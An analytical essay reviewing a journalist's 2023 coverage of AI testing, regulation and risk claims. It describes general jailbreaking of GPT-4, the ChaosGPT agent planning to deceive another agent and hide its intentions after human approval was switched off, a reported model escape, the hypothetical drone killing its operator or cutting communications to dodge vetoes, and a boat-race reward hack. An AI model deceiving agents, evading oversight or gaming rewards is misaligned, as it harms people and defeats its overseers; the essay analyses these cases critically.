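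OpenAI has let outside groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research, try some of its models before release. It describes their findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. This access partly answers William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, who had asked how ethical researchers could suggest fixes for a model they could not examine. But OpenAI decides whom to invite, and everyone else still depends on what it and its testers publish.

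### The jailbreakers

Other people were already testing GPT-4 without OpenAI's permission. Xiang interviewed two students for the Vice article *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. Alex Albert, at the University of Washington, ran a website about jailbreaks. Vaibhav Kumar, at Georgia Tech, had got around GPT-4's safeguards less than two days after its release.

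Albert worried less about a model that swore or gave bad advice than about a time when a more powerful model exists and "we are unable to discern its values" because companies have chosen them in private. He argued that if OpenAI decides what a model can and can't say, it should be very specific about its values and let the public comment on them. He also thought that the more people tested the models, the better.

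Kumar wanted OpenAI to pay the public for reporting faults. He also wanted a larger and more varied red team, the people a company asks to attack its model before release. Aviv Ovadya, who had been on GPT-4's red team, partly supported him, tweeting that such work was incredibly important but "far from sufficient". OpenAI did not respond to Motherboard's request for comment.

Motherboard also ran Kumar's jailbreaks, prompts that had made GPT-4 produce hateful and dangerous answers, a week after he sent them in. By then, OpenAI appeared to have fixed much of the problem. This is a good argument for outside testing but a weaker one for sharing jailbreaks openly, since anyone who finds them can use them until the company blocks them.

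A jailbreak is also a poor guide to a model's values. It shows what the model can produce once someone has bypassed its training, but Albert wanted to know what the training was for. You can learn more about that by asking ordinary questions and noticing what the model refuses to answer or which side it takes. Kumar's reasoning about the training data had a similar weakness. He thought GPT-4's data must contain toxic material because the model knew about the notorious forum 4chan. He was probably right, but GPT-4 could have learned about 4chan from news articles.

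OpenAI has since done some of what the two students wanted. In April 2023 it began paying for reports of security flaws. It excluded jailbreaks at first, but later offered rewards for certain ones related to biology. In May 2024 it published the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and it has since asked the public for comments. Users can now compare a model's answers with a written standard, though OpenAI still has the final say on it. Albert went on to work for OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

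### Microsoft's "sparks"

Researchers at Microsoft had tested GPT-4 months before the public could. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They reported that it came strikingly close to human performance on new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology. It could write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and draw a unicorn by writing code for a drawing program. Following a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, they defined intelligence as a general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience.

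Xiang was not impressed by Microsoft's paper on GPT-4. Her text appears to survive in *New Microsoft paper claims GPT-4 shows “Sparks of AGI”* (Griffin, 2023), which still includes a statement that Microsoft gave "to Motherboard". She pointed out that the researchers admit in their introduction that GPT-4 doesn't come close to doing everything a person can and has no goals of its own. They also list many faults, including that GPT-4 makes up facts, cannot tell when it is guessing and has trouble planning. Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, had invented financial figures for the clothing company Gap at Microsoft's demonstration.

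She also quoted Altman, who had called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". *Microsoft Boasts About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary on the business site Leaders.com, credits Vice with this contrast. Microsoft told Motherboard it was "not focused on trying to achieve AGI". Xiang concluded that GPT-4's limitations and biases largely outweighed the sparks of AGI.

The list of faults is a useful corrective to the paper's title, but it does not contradict a claim that something exists in an early and incomplete form. The story also wrongly says that the researchers relied on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They made up new tasks, such as the unicorn, because OpenAI had not given them full details of GPT-4's training data and they worried that it might include every existing benchmark.

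Xiang could have made more of the secrecy. The researchers worked for OpenAI's biggest investor and had tested an early version of GPT-4 that other scientists could not use, so nobody outside could repeat their experiments. Even they didn't know everything that had gone into the model. Later models are far better than GPT-4 at planning and mathematics, so Bubeck and colleagues were right to see it as a beginning. Whether GPT-4 was an early AGI still depends on how you define AGI.

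### Licences for new models

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate companies like his. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* described his proposals for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models, a set of safety standards, and audits by independent experts. According to a rough transcript in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, Altman wanted the standards to cover dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a nimble agency would be the best approach, Altman said, "Yes, we'd be enthusiastic."

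Xiang saw this as a familiar lobbying tactic, in which a big company asks for rules that its smaller competitors will struggle to meet. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Motherboard that OpenAI and Google could use licences to slow down rivals that lack the money or lawyers to comply. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies decide what they must answer for and how they are checked. People on the free-market right made much the same objection. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the plan "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and argued that it would help China catch up. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, objected on free-speech grounds, and AIwire (2023) quotes him comparing a licence to write code with a licence to write or speak.

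How much a licence would hurt small companies depends on who needs one. Altman had asked for licences only "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", a phrase that Xiang quotes but doesn't discuss. A week later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should not face licences or audits. If the threshold were high enough, most start-ups would never reach it. But the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI CEO tells Congress to require licenses for advanced artificial intelligence* noted that Altman did not tell the senators what counted as an advanced model, so the critics had good reason to worry about where the threshold would be set. A new company trying to catch up with OpenAI would also have to cross it eventually.

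There is a serious safety case for licences, which Xiang's story hardly considers. Anderljung and colleagues, some of them OpenAI staff, made it two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that powerful models can spread quickly. If that is right, a regulator that acts only after something goes wrong may be too late. A company that tests its model for longer also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, unless both have to pass the same test. Licences would suit OpenAI, which is a reason to keep the company from writing the rules, but doesn't show that there should be no rules.

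Xiang's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. Programmers worldwide develop AI, many of them on free, shared projects, and a US agency has little power over what they put online. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since released strong models that Americans can download. Xiang also noticed that Altman's plan didn't address the senators' questions about copyright and training data. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified alongside Altman, made a similar complaint at the hearing, according to AIwire. OpenAI could have obtained a licence under this plan without telling the public any more about how it had trained GPT-4.

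Congress never created the agency. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included letting independent experts test their models before release. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but he did not require them to get permission before a release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Altman told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous". His change of mind makes it less likely that licences were essential to OpenAI's business plan, and it makes his enthusiasm for them in 2023 look rather shallow.

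A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to hold a licence either. In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence, and neither California's law nor the companies' voluntary commitments give anyone that power.

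## Claims that AI could turn on people or end humanity

At the hearing where he asked for licences, Altman also told senators that AI could "cause significant harm to the world". People in the field were already arguing about how bad that harm might get. Xiang doubted two open letters on the subject and made light of a program instructed to destroy humanity. She took seriously the story of an Air Force drone that had supposedly turned on its operator, and had to correct her article about it.

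### The pause letter

In late March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. Other AI work could go on. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

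Xiang reported in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* that the launch went badly. The first signatures included fake ones for Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute removed them and stopped displaying new names until it had checked each one. Xiang also wrote that real signatories had "walked back their positions". That fits Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, but hardly Gary Marcus, who said that although the letter wasn't perfect, "the spirit is right".

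Most of the story covers critics who thought the letter drew attention away from present harms. Bender was especially annoyed because the letter's first citation is a paper she co-wrote. She said the paper's warnings "have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about people gaining too much power, and about damage to public information and the environment. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called the letter "essentially misdirection". She wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, and she wanted laws on where they can use their models. Timnit Gebru pointed out that the letter raised concerns about successors to GPT-4 but did not address the complaints about GPT-4 itself.

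Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but expected the hype to make companies lock their models down further, which would make security flaws harder for outsiders to fix. His fear was reasonable, since OpenAI had just cited safety as one reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret.

Xiang's story makes the two sides seem further apart than they were. Bengio told reporters that power over AI was becoming dangerously concentrated. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the current risk was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Bender could have said much the same, but Xiang heard "hints of fear-mongering" and complained that the two men offered no concrete measure beyond the pause. The letter's proposals also included a dedicated regulator, watermarks on AI-generated material, and legal liability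 for harm. Xiang quoted its questions about lost jobs, nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, but left out the preceding question, about whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda.

Her account of longtermism is no better. She called it "a kind of secular religion" that preaches getting rich to solve the problems of the far future. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and some of its supporters are very rich. But anyone who thinks AI might kill people within a few decades can worry about that without caring about the distant future.

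### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence appeal on 30 May that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that the new appeal had no more nuance but did not call for a pause.

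Xiang covered it the same day in *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, whose full headline ended with the words "Are Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This". The ending refers to a comedy sketch in which a man dressed as a hot dog offers to help find whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car. Bender told Xiang the statement looked like "a media stunt", and Luccioni again called it misdirection. Xiang slightly misread the statement, writing that it gave AI as much chance of causing extinction as pandemics and nuclear war. It compares how urgently governments should treat these risks and does not estimate their likelihood.

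The misdirection argument is strongest if nobody is lying. Even if Altman sincerely fears extinction, lawmakers have limited time, and a rule against some future catastrophe costs OpenAI little today, while a rule about training data could immediately cost it a lot. Telling people that your product might end the world also tells investors that it is powerful. Signing the statement didn't commit the companies to doing anything.

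Xiang had some evidence for this. A week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union over the AI Act, which would require the company to summarize the copyrighted material in its training data. She left out that Altman had withdrawn the threat before her story appeared. But Time magazine reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the Act. Musk had also incorporated his own AI company in the same month he signed the call for a pause.

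The argument fits the executives who signed much better than it fits everyone else. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists and pandemic scientists among the signatories, and most of them did not sell AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. So Xiang was wrong to write that the statement came from "the exact same people" who profit from AI. Her critics also had interests. Hugging Face, for example, hosts open models and would benefit from rules that force its closed rivals to disclose more. None of this shows whether AI could cause extinction.

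In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested 10,800 people to see whether worry about AI catastrophe crowds out worry about immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. Legislators may behave differently from survey respondents, but the EU addressed both in the AI Act it passed in 2024, which requires the training-data summary and puts extra safety duties on the most powerful models.

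In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. Marketing is a poor explanation for the letter, because many signatories own shares in companies that such a system could slow down.

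But the letter asks governments to prepare a brake, not to use it. By one count on 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, complained that it was still "softpedaling". The letter also doesn't mention copyright or data workers, so Luccioni and Gebru could make the same objection to it.

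Anthropic has since gone a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That effect is tiny, but Anthropic is giving up time in a race where six weeks matter. The fear now looks sincere, at least at Anthropic, though the best version of the misdirection argument never quite denied that it was.

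### ChaosGPT

A week after the pause letter, an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT five goals, including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program released a few days earlier.

Auto-GPT sends the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. The model writes its reasoning, a plan and a command, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the next prompt. The program saves notes in files as its memory and can start further copies of GPT to help. The user normally approves each step, but ChaosGPT's owner switched on "continuous mode", which removes that check.

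Jason Koebler wrote Motherboard's first story on ChaosGPT, *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), on 7 April. ChaosGPT had googled "most destructive weapons", found an article on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It then started a second agent to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its instructions. The trick failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. At the time of the story, it had posted two tweets to an audience of 19.

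Five days later, Xiang's follow-up, *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, reported that the AI was trying manipulation instead. It planned to conceal its true intentions, then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed". It now had around 2,600 followers, though probably more because of press coverage than any skill at manipulation. Xiang concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear", since language models can write but can't collect weapons.

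Xiang was right about ChaosGPT, and sensible to write "currently", but her reason was weaker. In a loop like Auto-GPT's, the software carries out commands the model writes, so what an agent can do depends on the model's ability and its tools, both of which can improve. She also called its output "simply an echo" of science fiction and other human writing. Perhaps it was, but a command does the same damage wherever the model learned to write it. ChaosGPT was also a poor test of whether AI might turn on people, because a person had told it to. Its failed attempt to deceive another agent was more interesting, since nobody had asked for that step.

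Agents have improved a lot since. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. OpenAI now sells personal agents that send email and buy things for their users. According to thezvi, an OpenAI model got out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

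### The drone that never attacked its operator

On 1 June 2023 Xiang and her colleague Matthew Gault published a story about a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton had spoken about the risks of autonomous weapons at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London the week before. The society's account, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. In this account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to. When the trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

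Extracts were already spreading on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Motherboard's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The update notes in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* record what happened next:

- At 8:37 pm on 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. They also corrected a line that blamed a judge, not a lawyer, for court filings with cases invented by ChatGPT.
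- At 12:55 am on 2 June, they changed the story and headline because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation.
- At 7:30 am, they changed both again, because the society had sent a statement in which Hamilton said he "misspoke". He had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

The final headline was "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". By then, screenshots of the first headline were circulating. *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023) debunked a copy on Instagram days later, and *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) debunked a video that repeated the story.

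Much of the blame lies with Hamilton and the society. On its page, the society described a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", and Motherboard repeated this accurately. But it isn't clear from either phrase whose test it was. In the first version of its article, Motherboard stated as fact that the Air Force had conducted it, presumably because Hamilton said "we".

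Xiang and Gault had contacted the Air Force, but they published before it answered. Phoning Hamilton's unit might not have helped, because when Defense News asked for him that same Thursday, the unit said he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Air Force's spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, was easier to reach, and she had given Insider a denial by early Friday morning. If Motherboard had waited overnight, it could still have run a good story, reporting that a colonel had described a test and that the Air Force said it never took place.

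Xiang usually called several outside experts, but this story quotes none. One such call might have been enough to cast doubt on the claim. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* describes a morning of calls to defence and AI experts, all of whom were "very sceptical" even before Hamilton's correction. The defence site The War Zone was also hasty, running the claim while it waited for the Air Force to respond, under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*.

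Hamilton was the only source for the test, and he has withdrawn his claim, so there is little reason to suspect that the Air Force is covering something up. Full Fact does acknowledge in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it can't check every simulation the military has run, and that it couldn't find out where the thought experiment came from.

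### Why the drone's arithmetic still works

Some invented numbers illustrate Hamilton's point. A drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator will veto four of them, but the drone may fire if it hears nothing. Obeying the vetoes scores 60 points, while killing the operator first lets the drone destroy all ten sites and score 100. The designers then deduct 50 points for killing the operator, which reduces that score to 50 and makes obeying the better option. But they forgot to set a penalty for destroying the communications tower, which also stops the vetoes, so the drone can still score 100 that way.

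| Invented scores | No penalty | 50-point penalty for killing the operator | Same penalty, and no strike without a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator first | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Cut communications first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

*Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), from the aviation blog Fear of Landing, explains that the penalty doesn't change the drone's objective. The designers could also penalize destroying the tower, but the drone might then do best by flying out of radio range.

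The fix in the last column is better, and it reveals a flaw in Hamilton's story. If the drone needs a "yes" before each strike, it gains nothing by killing the operator. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* (2023) noticed this. Another suggested rewarding the drone for accepting a veto, and someone replied that it would then report every grain of dust as a target to get more vetoes.

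In reinforcement learning, the training software tries out many actions and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. If a shot at the tower happens to raise the score, the drone's model will fire at the tower more often, without needing to understand why or to resent the operator.

Hamilton's reasoning can be sound even though the event never happened, because it is a claim about which action scores best under certain rules, and that can be checked by hand. He went too far in saying that the Air Force wouldn't "need to" run the experiment. Only a test could show whether a system would learn that action in training, or whether other safeguards would stop it. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.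 That should help, as long as the first computer can't interfere with the second.

Xiang and Gault could have used a real example. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same three targets and repeatedly catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.
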